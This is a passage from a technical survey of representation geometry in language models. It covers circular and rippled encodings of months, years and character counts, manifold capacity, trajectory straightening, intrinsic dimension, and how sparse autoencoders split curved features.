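Here $\sigma$ measures how slowly the scores fall off. At $\sigma = 1$, they fall by a factor of about 2.7 over six months. The variance of each pair is proportional to $a_n^2$, so the second pair has $(1+\pi^2)/(1+4\pi^2)$, or about 27 per cent, of the variance of the first, and the third has about 12 per cent. If the scores fell by the same factor in a single month, the second pair would have over 60 per cent of the first pair's variance. However slowly the scores fall, the second pair has at least a quarter of the first pair's variance, so this theory always predicts ripples. A plot of the top two components shows a clean circle only because it omits them.

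The months form much the same shape in Gemma 2 2B, a language model with 26 layers. "May" is an exception because its use as a verb pulls it off the circle, both in word embeddings and in Gemma when the model sees the word on its own. But when "May" follows the words "The month of the year is", it moves into its place on the circle over successive layers. A theory of fixed word embeddings can't explain how the model makes this correction.

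### Years and wars

Years don't wrap around, so their part of the matrix is not circulant. Karkada and colleagues also solved this case. The coordinates are still sines and cosines, but the waves no longer complete a whole number of cycles over the range. The first component runs from the early years to the late ones, and the second is high in the middle and low at both ends. Together they trace a horseshoe whose ends curl inwards. This probably explains why Engels and colleagues found the years of the twentieth century on a ring in GPT-2, although 1999 and 1900 are not neighbours.

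The symmetry is only approximate. Wikipedia has an unusually large number of articles about the two world wars, so the years of those wars don't occur together at the rates expected from the intervals between them. The curve of years has kinks in those places, which suggests that its shape depends on the text.

The same mathematics explains why linear probes work well on curved representations. A weighted sum of waves can approximate a straight line, and each additional wave improves the approximation. For a one-dimensional concept, Karkada and colleagues proved that the squared error of the best probe falls at least about as fast as one over the number of components it uses. A probe can therefore recover the year from a handful of components, even though none of them varies linearly with the year.

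### The circle without any pairs of months

Karkada and colleagues found that the months still formed a circle in the right order even after they deleted the information about how often months occur together. They set the score for every pair of months to zero, as if any two months occurred together exactly as often as chance predicts, and then computed 1,000-dimensional embeddings for a vocabulary of 25,000 words. The similarities between the months' embeddings closely matched the deleted scores.

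How often each month occurs near other words still indicated the order of the months. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", while "beach" occurs more often near "August". Months with similar neighbours get similar embeddings even if the scores between the months themselves are all zero. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

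To explain this, the group assumed that each word $i$ has a favourite time of year $t_i$ and becomes more common around it:

$$P(i \mid t) = P(i)\,\big(1 + g(t - t_i)\big)$$

The function $g$ peaks at zero and falls off on both sides. The score for any two words then depends only on the gap between the times of year when they are used most, so the matrix is circulant for the whole seasonal vocabulary. Its largest eigenvalues grow with the number of seasonal words, but deleting the month pairs changes only 144 entries, so the deletion has little effect when there are enough seasonal words.

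The small number of dimensions also matters. With as many dimensions as words, the embeddings could reproduce almost every detail of the matrix, including the deleted entries. With 1,000 dimensions for 25,000 words, they can keep only the broadest patterns, such as the season.

### When overlap helps

In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, overlap between features hurt performance, so the network had to keep it low. The features mostly occurred independently, unlike real words. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained a similar network on 1.6 million Wikipedia passages. The network's input was a list of which of 10,000 words appeared in a passage, and it learned to compress this list into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it.

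With real text, some of the overlap improved the reconstruction. "December" and "Christmas" often occur together, so the presence of one is evidence for the other, and overlap between their directions adds that evidence to the reconstruction. The twelve months formed a circle at 1,000 dimensions, with "Christmas" and "summer" next to the months they usually accompany.

The group also trained networks on twelve artificial features with the same kind of cyclic correlation and varied the number of dimensions. With fewer than six dimensions, the features formed a circle. With six to ten, they formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. With twelve, each feature had its own direction at right angles to the rest, with no trace of the cycle. In these networks, the correlations determined the shape of the arrangement only when there were too few dimensions to give each feature its own. A penalty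 on large weights, which is standard in training language models, also favoured arrangements that follow the correlations.

However, a shortage of space may not always be necessary. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) trained transformers and other networks to memorize which points in a graph are connected. The learned embeddings reflected distances across the whole graph, even between points that never appeared together in training. The networks could instead have given every point an arbitrary embedding and stored the connections in a lookup table. The geometry appeared even though no limit ruled out such a table, and even when the table would have been just as compact.

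In a minimal two-layer network, Noroozizadeh and colleagues traced the effect to training itself, which favours the leading eigenvectors even when the network has no need to save space. They don't know whether the same holds for transformers. Their result may differ from Prieto and colleagues' because the tasks differ. A network that has to reconstruct each word does best if every word has a separate direction, but one that predicts what comes next can treat words with similar neighbours alike.

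### Chords and stars

Months are a simple case because their only symmetry is a shift along the calendar. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the argument to any group of transformations that leaves the co-occurrence scores unchanged. It proves that the group determines which waves the embeddings must consist of, so only the strength of each wave depends on the text.

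One test of the theory used the 24 major and minor chords in 371 chorales by Bach. Musicians can transpose a chord, which moves all its notes by the same interval, or invert it, which turns major chords into minor ones and minor chords into major ones. If neither operation affected which chords occur together, 19 numbers would determine all 300 co-occurrence scores. Those 19 numbers accounted for 82 per cent of the variation, and none of 2,000 random relabellings of the chords came close. The theory then predicts that the major and minor chords form two interleaved circles in the order musicians call the circle of fifths (C, G, D and so on). The embeddings matched this prediction with an average cosine similarity of 0.98.

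But once the scores have the symmetry, the circles in the embeddings follow by proof, so the high match adds little evidence. ChordBERT, a small transformer trained on chord sequences, has the same circles, with a match of 0.91. This is better evidence because the proof does not cover transformers. However, that prediction came from the similarities between ChordBERT's own activations, not from counts of chords in its training data.

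Stars are a harder test of the theory. Other researchers had found that language models place 188 stars and constellations on a sphere that resembles the night sky. If the similarity of two stars depends only on the angle between them, there should be further components beyond the sphere. These should be spherical harmonics, the equivalent of sines and cosines on a sphere, in blocks of three, five, seven and so on. Storan and colleagues found this sequence in five of the seven models they examined.

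The search for a source in text was less conclusive. Embeddings from four stargazing guides (131,000 tokens in total) matched true positions in the sky with a cosine similarity of 0.55, compared with 0.22 for shuffled positions and 0.92 for the language model Mistral Large 2. The researchers had chosen these guides from 24 astronomy books because their word counts tracked distances in the sky, which made a match more likely. A sample of Wikipedia 130 times larger showed no such relation, because most of the names have other uses there. In a simulation, 32 to 64 times as much stargazing text would have closed the gap with the model, and a large language model's training data could easily include that much.

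### Ripples as a way to save space

Gurnee and colleagues explain ripples without using word counts. They start from an ideal representation of 150 character counts, in which each count is similar to its close neighbours, so that a small error does little harm, and unrelated to all the others. This is easy to achieve with 150 dimensions. The table of similarities between counts then has a narrow band of high values along the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

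The model can use only a few dimensions, so it has to approximate the table of similarities. Gurnee and colleagues joined the two ends of the range of counts to form a circle, which avoids complications at the ends. The best five-dimensional approximation keeps the five leading eigenvectors and drops the rest. The similarities then oscillate above and below zero instead of falling to zero and staying there, an effect engineers call ringing.

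In the extreme case where each value should resemble only itself, two values an angle $\theta$ apart have similarity $(1 + 2\cos\theta + 2\cos 2\theta)/5$ in the five-dimensional version.

| Angle between the values | Ideal similarity | Five dimensions | Flat circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10° | 0 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| 36° | 0 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| 72° | 0 | 0.00 | 0.31 |
| 104° | 0 | −0.25 | −0.24 |
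| 144° | 0 | 0.00 | −0.81 |
| 180° | 0 | 0.20 | −1 |

The five-dimensional curve separates nearby values better than the flat circle and keeps the similarity between distant values closer to zero, but it creates some false similarity at the far side. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the probes for character count show the same rebound in similarity, with two faint bands on each side of the diagonal. Across the model's early layers, the curve becomes sharper and the ringing grows stronger, as expected from the argument.

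Gurnee and colleagues then simulated 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions to check whether ripples appear without any eigenvector computation. Each point attracted its six nearest neighbours on either side in the sequence and repelled all the others. The points settled into a rippled loop with the same ringing. On a sphere in three dimensions, they settled into a curve like the seam of a baseball, which resembles the curves for colours, dates and years that Modell and colleagues had published a few months earlier.

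Crowding explains only part of the shape of Claude's curve. The attention heads that detect the end of a line also need a linear map that slides the whole curve along itself. Such a map exists for a curve made of sines and cosines, because each sine-cosine pair can be rotated, but not for most of the curves from the simulation.

Ripples also occur outside text models. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) examines how InceptionV1, an image classifier, represents the orientation of curved edges. Waves that complete two and three cycles over the full range of orientations hold 18 and 12 per cent of the variance, respectively. The researchers ran the same analysis on a pure circle, with and without added noise, and found almost no variance in those waves, so the ripples are not an artefact of the method.

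### Distance along the curve

A curve could keep values in order and still stretch some parts of the range. Modell and colleagues worked out when it wouldn't. They assume that, for values close together, the cosine similarity of two representations depends only on the distance $d$ between the values: it equals $g(d^2)$ for some smooth function $g$ that decreases from 1. For two vectors $u$ and $v$ of length one,

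$$\|u-v\|^2 = 2 - 2\,g(d^2) \approx -2\,g'(0)\,d^2$$

Each small step along the curve is therefore $\sqrt{-2g'(0)}$ times as long as the corresponding step in the concept. Adding up the steps gives the same ratio for any path, so distance along the curve is proportional to distance in the concept. The straight-line distance between far-apart values may not be proportional, because the curve can bend back towards itself.

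Modell and colleagues tested this by estimating distances along the curves. For dates in an OpenAI text-embedding model, these distances correlated at 0.97 with the number of days between the dates. Colours fitted less well. For years in GPT-2 small, the relation failed because neighbouring years were further apart when they were recent than when they were early. The correlation rose to 0.99 when the researchers replaced each year with the logarithm of the number of years between it and 2019, when GPT-2 was released. On this scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is nearly six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901. They chose the scale after seeing the first test fail, so the high correlation is weaker evidence than it appears.

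Stretching is a problem for the account based on symmetry, which treats every year alike. The stretching may still come from the training text, if writers distinguish recent years more finely than distant ones. Claude's representation of character counts is distorted in the opposite direction, with less resolution for larger counts. That would fit an account based on usefulness if errors near the end of a long line matter less, but nobody has tested this.

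### Changing the text or the task

Karkada and colleagues' circles and Gurnee and colleagues' ringing come from the same calculation, which takes a table of similarities that depend only on the distance between values and keeps its leading eigenvectors. Karkada and colleagues build the table from counts in a body of text, while Gurnee and colleagues derive it from what the task requires. To separate the two explanations, we need cases where the text and the task would produce different shapes.

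Fu and colleagues trained the same transformer on several versions of a web corpus, each missing different information about numbers, then tested how well a linear probe could read a number's last digit. A score of 0 means chance accuracy and 100 means perfect accuracy.

| Training text | Score for the last digit |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 85 |
| At most one number in each training sequence | 45 |
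| Numbers exchanged with those from other texts | 29 |
| Numbers replaced at random, with the same frequencies | About 0 |

The peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 were almost identical in all four versions. Producing them required only information about how often each number appears, but a readable digit required information about which words and numbers appear together.

In transformers trained only on addition, where ordinary text could have no influence, the task and its notation determined the shape. With numbers of up to nine digits, split into three-digit tokens, the networks developed readable periods of 2, 5 and 10. Every output token in this format is a sum modulo 1,000, so the network has to work with remainders. In base 15, the periods were 3, 5 and 15. When each number was a single token, remainders never came up, and the representation varied with the random starting point and the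 training method.

Prieto and colleagues found the same in a network that had to judge where one American city lies relative to another. Each pair of cities occurred only once in the data, so there were no correlations to copy. The network still arranged the cities as a map, because subtracting coordinates is an easy way to get the answer. Removing the two map coordinates cut accuracy from 98 to 22 per cent, while keeping only those coordinates left it at 93 per cent.

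### What a circle is evidence of

The months form a circle even in word embeddings, which have no later layers that could use it to calculate. If text statistics are enough to produce the shape there, finding it in a language model is little evidence of how the model uses it. Consistent with this, GPT-2 has a calendar circle but can't do calendar sums, and Llama-3.1-8B has one but does its sums in base 10. Gupta and colleagues also cite the statistical results as a reason to separate claims about a representation's shape from claims about computation.

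A model may still use a circle that comes from the text. Translation symmetry produces pairs of sines and cosines, which are what a model needs to move forward by a fixed step with a rotation. Training could take advantage of a circle that was already there. The later layers that read the day from Mistral's weekday circle may be an example.

Adding the shape deliberately might show whether it helps, but the one attempt so far was inconclusive. *Inducing Fourier Geometry* (2026) trained a model of stars with an extra penalty that favoured smooth changes between similar stars. The representation of temperature took on the sines and cosines that Karkada and colleagues predict, and the model performed better. It remains unclear whether the sines and cosines themselves helped or whether any smooth representation would have done as well.

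Prieto and colleagues suggest checking whether a shape matches real co-occurrences in the data. If it does, we can explain the shape without assuming the model uses it. If it doesn't, the shape more likely formed because the task required it. By this test, the character-count curve is much better evidence of use than the weekday circle. Karkada and colleagues list the curve among the shapes their theory explains, but their experiments cover only months, dates, years and places, which all have names that occur in text. No word in a wrapped paragraph means "42 characters into the line". Claude has to compute that number with several attention heads, and it is hard to see why training would produce them if nothing later in the model used the result.

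## What do neuroscience's measures of population geometry show in language models?

Researchers could look for a curve of character counts or a triangle of beliefs because they knew which variable they wanted. For most of what a language model represents, nobody can name the variable, and often there is no order, as with nouns and verbs. Neuroscientists have the same problem with objects such as dogs and cats, and have developed measures that describe a set of activations without ordering it.

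These measures use "manifold" in a second sense. An object manifold is the cloud of all activations that belong to one category. If an animal sees a dog from many angles and distances, the responses of its neurons form one cloud, and its responses to a cat form another. The responses may trace a curve inside the dog's cloud as the viewing angle changes, but recognizing the dog requires ignoring that variation. In a language model, all the activations at the word "Monday" form one object manifold, and the weekday circle joins the centres of seven such clouds.

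*Neural population geometry* (Chung and Abbott, 2021) sets out a research programme based on such shapes for both brains and artificial networks. One of its central ideas is untangling, in which successive stages of processing reshape the clouds until a flat boundary can separate them.

### How many clouds fit

Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky (2017), in *Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds*, calculated how many clouds of points a flat boundary can classify. Each of $P$ clouds in $N$ dimensions is labelled plus or minus at random. A linear readout, which is a weighted sum with a threshold, succeeds if it puts every point of every cloud on the correct side of the boundary. As $P$ grows, the fraction of labellings for which such a readout exists falls from nearly one to nearly zero. When $N$ is large, this drop is abrupt, and the ratio $\alpha = P/N$ at which it happens is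 the manifold capacity.

For single points, the capacity is 2. For clouds that fill whole flat subspaces of $D$ dimensions, it is $2/(1+2D)$, because the readout has to ignore $D$ directions for every cloud. Real clouds lie between these limits. If a cloud has many dimensions and isn't very small, the capacity is approximately

$$\alpha \approx \frac{1 + 1/R^2}{D}$$

where $R$ is the cloud's radius, measured relative to the distance of its centre from zero.

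| Radius | Dimension | Capacity | Clouds separable in 1,000 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (single points) | 0 | 2 | 2,000 |
| 1 | 20 | 0.1 | 100 |
| 1 | 40 | 0.05 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 0.1 | 100 |
| Unlimited | 20 | 0.049 | 49 |

Small, low-dimensional clouds are the easiest to separate, but a decrease in either size or dimension can offset an increase in the other. Clouds with half the radius can have two and a half times as many dimensions at the same capacity.

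Only some parts of a cloud affect where the boundary can go, so Chung and colleagues find each cloud's anchor point, a single point that could replace the whole cloud without moving the boundary. The anchor point shifts when the other clouds move. The radius $R$ and dimension $D$ in the formula describe how it varies, so they differ from the radius and dimension PCA would give.

The theory assumes that the clouds are randomly oriented, but those of real categories aren't. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) describes a newer version that avoids such assumptions by working from the data. Researchers project the real activations onto random subspaces and find the critical number of dimensions at which a linear readout starts to succeed. The capacity is the number of clouds divided by that critical number of dimensions.

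### Words and parts of speech

Mamou, Le and colleagues (2020) were the first to apply the theory to transformers, in *Emergence of Separable Manifolds in Deep Language Representations*. They worked mainly with BERT, an older model trained to predict hidden words from the text on both sides. They collected a cloud of 50 activations from different sentences for each of 80 common words, and built similar clouds for 33 parts of speech and other categories.

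When a word was masked in BERT's input, the capacity for words and for parts of speech rose from layer to layer as the model predicted the missing word. When the word was visible, the capacity for words was highest at the start and then fell, because each layer mixed in more of the surrounding sentence. The capacity for parts of speech also fell, but less steeply.

Ambiguous words such as "run", which can be a noun or a verb, were an exception. For words with at least three possible parts of speech, part-of-speech capacity rose across the layers, even though the words were visible. BERT had to use the context to determine each word's part of speech.

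Other researchers had found that probes identify parts of speech more accurately in later layers, which seems to contradict the falling capacity. Mamou and colleagues found that probe accuracy rose across the layers when they used 80 per cent of the examples for training, but fell when they used 10 per cent. They attribute this to the parts of speech separating within each word while the clouds for all words together become more tangled. A probe with plenty of data can use the separation within words.

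Unlike the other categories, the depth of a word in the sentence's grammatical tree lost capacity across the layers even when the word was hidden. Depth is a number, and Mamou and colleagues suggest that a measure based on classification may miss how a network represents it. Capacity depends on whether a readout can separate *any* random half of the clouds from the other half. A curve puts neighbouring values close together, which makes it hard to give 42 and 43 opposite labels. A well-ordered curve can therefore have a low capacity and still be the right representation for a later layer to use.

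### Capacity while a model reasons

Capacity has since been more informative when researchers track it over time instead of across layers. In *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chun, Polo and Chung (2026) gave Ministral 3 8B Reasoning nested logical expressions such as "((True and False) or (True xor True))". The larger expressions had 31 operations each. The model answered correctly 99 per cent of the time when it wrote out the steps, and 59 per cent when it had to answer at once.

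For each operation, the researchers sorted the activations from 256 expressions into two clouds, one for true results and one for false. The capacity for that operation was near its baseline at first, rose sharply just before the model wrote the result, and then fell back. It rose again, by a smaller amount, when the model needed the result for a later operation.

A linear probe could still read the result with over 90 per cent accuracy while the model computed the next two operations, even though the capacity was already close to the baseline. Chun and colleagues use "retention" for what the probe measures and "readiness" for what capacity measures. The two can differ because a probe needs only one good direction among thousands, while high capacity requires the two clouds to stay separable in a small random sample of directions.

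The second rise might only mean that the model was about to write the earlier result again. But capacity still rose when the researchers made the model write asterisks in place of the values. They found the same pattern in two other models and in a task where Ministral had to decide from a prose paragraph whether an applicant met several criteria.

The pulse is good evidence about when the model makes a result easy to read. The researchers infer that the model then rotates old results away to make room for new ones. But capacity and probe accuracy are both measured from the activations, so they can't establish that the next step would fail without the pulse. All the tasks also had a fixed tree of steps, so it isn't clear whether open-ended reasoning would look the same.

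### Do models straighten sentences?

Instead of sorting activations into categories, one can join them in the order of the text. Neuroscientists had proposed that the visual system turns the winding path of a video's images into a straighter path of neural responses, because a straight path is easier to extrapolate. Hosseini and Fedorenko (2023), in *Large language models implicitly learn to straighten neural sentence trajectories*, tested this idea on GPT-2 models. If $x_k$ is the activation at token $k$ in some layer, the step to the next token is $v_k = x_{k+1} - x_k$, and the curvature is the angle between successive steps:

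$$c_k = \arccos\left(\frac{v_{k+1}\cdot v_k}{\|v_{k+1}\|\,\|v_k\|}\right)$$

An angle of 0° means the path continues straight. Over 8,408 sentences, the average angle in GPT-2 XL fell from the first layer to the middle layers, then tended to rise towards the output. An untrained copy showed no such change, and larger models straightened the path more than smaller ones.

The path through GPT-2 XL's activations gets straighter but remains far from straight. If the activations were unrelated points in a high-dimensional space, each step would partly undo the last one, and the average angle between successive steps would be 120°. The angles in GPT-2 XL start near that value and fall by roughly 10°, so the path still turns by more than a right angle at each token. A model could not predict the next activation by continuing in the same direction.

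Hosseini and Fedorenko also found that sentences with more surprising words were more curved, though the correlation was weak, at no more than about 0.2. They found that the model's own continuations were straighter than people's. This may be because the model always chose the most probable next word, which made its text unusually predictable.

In *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma-2-27B random walks over a six-by-six grid of unrelated words, much like the grid Llama learned from its prompt in the manifold-steering study. As the walk grew longer, the model learned which words were neighbours, and the path of its representations in the middle layers became straighter. The path straightened even for steps between neighbours that had never appeared consecutively in the prompt.

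Straightness did not increase where the model had to work out an answer. In a list of questions and answers about countries and their capitals, the path became straighter at the repeated formatting between question and answer, but not at the answer, even though the model answered all the included cases correctly. With riddles, the path at the answer became less straight after eight examples. Straightness seems to reflect how smoothly a text continues, and it tells us little about how the model finds a capital city.

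The smoothness could come from the training text. *Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs* (2026) suggests that people plan a few words at a time, which gives their writing a short-range momentum that models learn to reproduce. Brains may also straighten language as they listen. *The human language processing system straightens natural speech* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) used brain scans and found that responses to speech follow the most curved paths in low-level auditory areas and straighter ones further along the cortex. Neither study of language models changed the curvature to see whether predictions got worse, so straightening may be a cause of good predictions or may only accompany them.

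### The hump in intrinsic dimension

The third measure needs neither categories nor word order. It estimates the intrinsic dimension of all the activations in a layer from the distances between neighbours. If $T_1$ and $T_2$ are the distances from a point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours, a common estimate is

$$\hat d = \frac{1}{\text{average of } \log(T_2/T_1)}$$

On a line, a point's second-nearest neighbour is typically twice as far away as its nearest. On a flat sheet it is typically 1.41 times as far, and in 20 dimensions only 1.04 times, because another neighbour can lie in so many directions.

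Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, found that the estimated intrinsic dimension rises to a peak and then falls across the layers of five language models. The activations at the peak were the first to be useful for other language tasks, and models that reached this high-dimensional phase earlier predicted text better. The paper concluded that the core of linguistic processing happens in this phase. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026) reproduced the peak in newer models, some of which had a second peak near the output.

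Estimates of intrinsic dimension rose in the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral 7B and Pythia-6.9B, but the quantity that rose can't be intrinsic dimension itself. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) starts from the fact that the layers of nearly all networks are Lipschitz maps, which can stretch distances only by up to a fixed factor. Such a map can bend or flatten a curve but can't spread it out into a sheet, so the true dimension can't rise from one layer to the next.

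Researchers already knew that these estimates are too low in high dimensions, but many treated them as lower bounds whose rises and falls were still meaningful. Schulte and Rügamer's proof shows that the direction of change can also be wrong, because an estimate can rise when the true value can't. There are also only finitely many prompts of a given length, so the activations are, strictly speaking, isolated points with dimension zero. The estimate can describe only how those points are spread out at the scale of the distances between them.

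The peak is real, and it is linked to useful activations. It may mark the layers where the model spreads texts out in the most varied ways. But it does not measure how many variables the model represents or how many curves there are to find.

### Readout and computation

All three measures have an advantage over searching for individual curves because they work on a whole layer without a list of its features. This makes them useful for finding where and when something changes. Measuring capacity still requires category labels, but not a theory of how the model represents those categories.

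These measures don't identify the operation a model uses. If we measured the capacity for the answer month while Llama-3.1-8B works out six months after August, we would expect that capacity to rise as the answer becomes available, whether the model rotates a calendar circle or adds 8 and 6. Researchers needed patching experiments to distinguish the two. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), which recommends borrowing such methods from neuroscience, likewise warns that measures of geometry alone can't support causal claims.

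### Barlow versus Hebb

Neuroscientists have argued for decades about whether to explain the brain through single cells or groups of cells. In 2018 Howard Eichenbaum called the dispute "Barlow versus Hebb". Horace Barlow treated individual neurons as detectors of particular features, while Donald Hebb proposed that the basic unit is the cell assembly, a group of neurons that are active together.

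Better recording methods have favoured the study of neural populations over single neurons. Chung and Abbott point out that many neurons in complex tasks respond to mixtures of several variables, so their individual tuning curves are hard to interpret. *Multiple Approaches to the Investigation of Cell Assembly in Memory Research* even calls the assembly a "central dogma" for studies of memory. But Li, Liu and Tsien (2016), in *Theory of Connectivity*, object that the concept is still poorly defined, since nobody has settled how large an assembly is or how the brain organizes it. *The geometry of cognition*, a 2026 review, argues against choosing between single cells and populations, because single-cell recordings remain essential and separate population codes can exist in tissue where individual cells respond to a continuous range of mixtures.

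Researchers can study the 28 neurons that help Llama add, either individually as detectors or together as an adding mechanism. Unlike Hebb's assemblies, this group has a working definition, because its members all write into the same subspace. Researchers can also switch off exactly these neurons and count the wrong answers, which is rarely possible in a brain.

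## What do sparse autoencoders do to a curve, and can the curve be recovered?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs several features to represent a curve. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, ten features split the character count between them. The training objective rewards this kind of splitting, although it contains no term for curves.

The splitting makes a dictionary harder to interpret. Someone who examines its atoms one by one may find one for cold weather and another for extreme heat without noticing that both belong to the same temperature scale.

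### Why sparsity splits a circle

Suppose that activations lie on a circle of radius one and that a dictionary has $n$ atoms spaced evenly around it. If only one atom may be active at a time, the reconstruction has to lie on that atom's line. The worst points are halfway between two atoms, at an angle of $\pi/n$ from each, so the largest error is

$$\sin(\pi/n)$$

This is about 0.31 for 10 atoms and 0.03 for 100. Every additional atom makes the reconstruction a little better.

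If two neighbouring atoms can be active at once, the error in the plane is zero, because every point between them is some mixture of the two. An SAE can only add atoms, so it needs at least three to reach the whole circle. Having more than three can't improve the reconstruction.

They can still reduce the sparsity penalty. In a standard SAE, the penalty is proportional to the sum of the atoms' activations. This sum is 1 for a point that lies exactly on an atom and $1/\cos(\pi/n)$ for a point halfway between two adjacent atoms.

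| Atoms on the circle | Largest error, one atom active | Largest total amount, two atoms active |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 1.05 |
| 24 | 0.13 | 1.009 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 1.0005 |

The penalty therefore keeps falling as the number of atoms grows, although the gains soon become tiny. Other SAEs fix the number of active atoms instead of applying a penalty. In these SAEs, using one atom for the circle instead of two frees the other to represent something else in the text.

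Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained standard SAEs on points from a circle and saw the same effect. The atoms spread out around the circle, each active on its own arc, and adding more atoms kept lowering the loss slightly until there were dozens.

### Capture, shattering and dilution

Like Engels and colleagues, Bhalla and colleagues model an activation as a sum of features that can each have several dimensions. In their version, each feature present contributes one point on its own shape:

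$$x = \sum_{i \in S} m_i, \qquad m_i \in \mathcal{M}_i$$

Here $S$ is the small set of concepts present in the text, and $\mathcal{M}_i$ is the shape for concept $i$. At the word "Monday", 42 characters into a line, the sum might include a point on the weekday circle and a point on the character-count curve.

An SAE can represent one of these shapes in three ways.

| | Size of the group of atoms | Active at any one point | What happens along the curve |
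|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | About the embedding dimension | The whole group | The same atoms change in strength |
| Shattering | Much larger | One atom, or very few | One atom takes over from another |
| Dilution | Much larger | Several overlapping atoms | The active set changes gradually |

Under capture, the atoms act as coordinate axes for the shape. Shattering and dilution are both forms of tiling. Dilution is the hardest of the three to interpret because many atoms cover the same stretch of the curve, and none of them marks a clear position or an axis.

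Bhalla and colleagues proved that an SAE can capture a shape under certain conditions. Their proof requires the shape to lie in a $k$-dimensional flat space and the dictionary to contain $k$ atoms that span exactly this space. Every pair of atoms in the dictionary must also be nearly at right angles, with a cosine similarity below $1/(2k-1)$. If the SAE reconstructs the shape with a small error, an idealized procedure that picks atoms one at a time can reconstruct every point from the $k$ spanning atoms alone, with an error of similar size.

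These conditions are hard to meet. For a flat circle, the similarities must stay below 1/3, but if ten atoms are spread evenly around the circle, neighbours have a similarity of 0.81. For a curve in six dimensions, like Claude's character counts, the similarities must stay below 1/11, so all atoms must be at least 85° apart. The theorem also assumes that the right atoms exist, and training may not produce them. A trained SAE chooses its atoms in a single step, which may work less well than the idealized search.

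To see what training produces, the researchers built 48 shapes in a 128-dimensional space, six each of circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, rolled-up sheets, helices, disks and line segments. Each data point was the sum of points from four randomly chosen shapes, plus a little noise. They trained SAEs with 512 atoms on two million of these data points, allowing between 3 and 25 atoms to be active at a time. For each shape, they then kept only the few atoms that best explained it and measured how much of the shape's true contribution remained.

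Capture worked best with a budget of about four active atoms. Smaller budgets shattered the shapes across unrelated groups of atoms, while larger ones produced dilution. The best budget is surprisingly low, because four of these shapes together have about ten embedding dimensions on average, which four atoms can't span. When atoms were instead grouped by which ones were active together, the groups matched the shapes most clearly at budgets of about 8 to 16.

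### How SAEs represent Llama's curves

Bhalla and colleagues then trained SAEs on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, using 500 million tokens. They tried five types (standard, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka), which differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity. The dictionaries had 32,768 or 65,536 atoms. They analysed only SAEs that explained more than 85 per cent of the variance in the activations, and tested these on concepts that included colours, temperatures, ages, weekdays, years and the formality of a sentence.

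None of these SAE types produced compact capture. The reconstruction of a shape kept improving as atoms were added, until their number was well above the shape's embedding dimension. This result is an average over concepts and SAE types, so it could hide exceptions. Still, it places current SAEs in the diluted regime, where the reconstruction contains the curve but spreads it over a large and partly redundant set of atoms.

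In most of the SAEs, some atoms for years responded to the last digit and others responded to the decade. For example, 1987 might activate one atom for years ending in 7 and another for the 1980s.

Bhalla and colleagues describe the years as lying on a helix. If the helix makes one turn per decade, years that end in the same digit lie next to one another on successive turns. An atom that is active in 1967, 1977 and 1987 would then cover a strip that runs along the helix from one turn to the next, rather than one stretch of the curve. Each decade atom would cover about one turn.

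Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a plain-language account of the same work, gives a simpler example, the curve for temperature. An atom labelled "Cold weather and its effects" is active at one end of the curve, and another for extreme heat is active at the other. Both labels are accurate, but a reader couldn't tell from them that the two atoms belong to a single scale.

### Do larger dictionaries keep splitting the same curves?

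If splitting a curve always helps a little, a larger dictionary might keep splitting common curves instead of learning rare concepts. Michaud and colleagues modeled this as a problem of allocating atoms. They assumed that the $i$-th most common feature has frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and that the loss on a feature with $n$ atoms is proportional to $n^{-\beta}$. A large $\alpha$ means rare features are very rare, and a small $\beta$ means extra atoms keep reducing the loss even when a feature already has many. The best allocation puts each new atom wherever it reduces the total loss most.

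When $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the number of features that the dictionary finds grows in proportion to its size $N$. When $\beta$ is smaller, the number of features grows only as

$$D(N) \propto N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

For example, with $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, a dictionary ten times larger finds only five times as many features. A single curve can cause the problem. In one simulation, the most common feature was a curve and all the others were single directions. A dictionary with 100 million atoms found only 3 million features, because the curve took up nearly all the other atoms.

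Whether this happens in practice depends on the shapes. When Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on hollow spheres with six to eight dimensions, the loss was still falling at 10,000 atoms, with $\beta$ at about 0.05. But when they let the points' distance from the origin vary between 0.5 and 2, the loss stopped falling at about two atoms per dimension, one for each direction along each axis.

The likely reason is that an atom becomes active when a weighted sum passes a fixed threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, an atom is active within about 26° of its own direction on a circle of radius one, and within about 63° on a circle of radius two. If the radius varies, no positive threshold keeps the atom active on the same arc.

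The researchers consider a varying radius more realistic, since the circles in GPT-2 grow and shrink with the strength of the feature. They regard this result as the best argument against the worry, but it can't cover every case, because SAEs do tile the years in Llama and the character counts in Claude.

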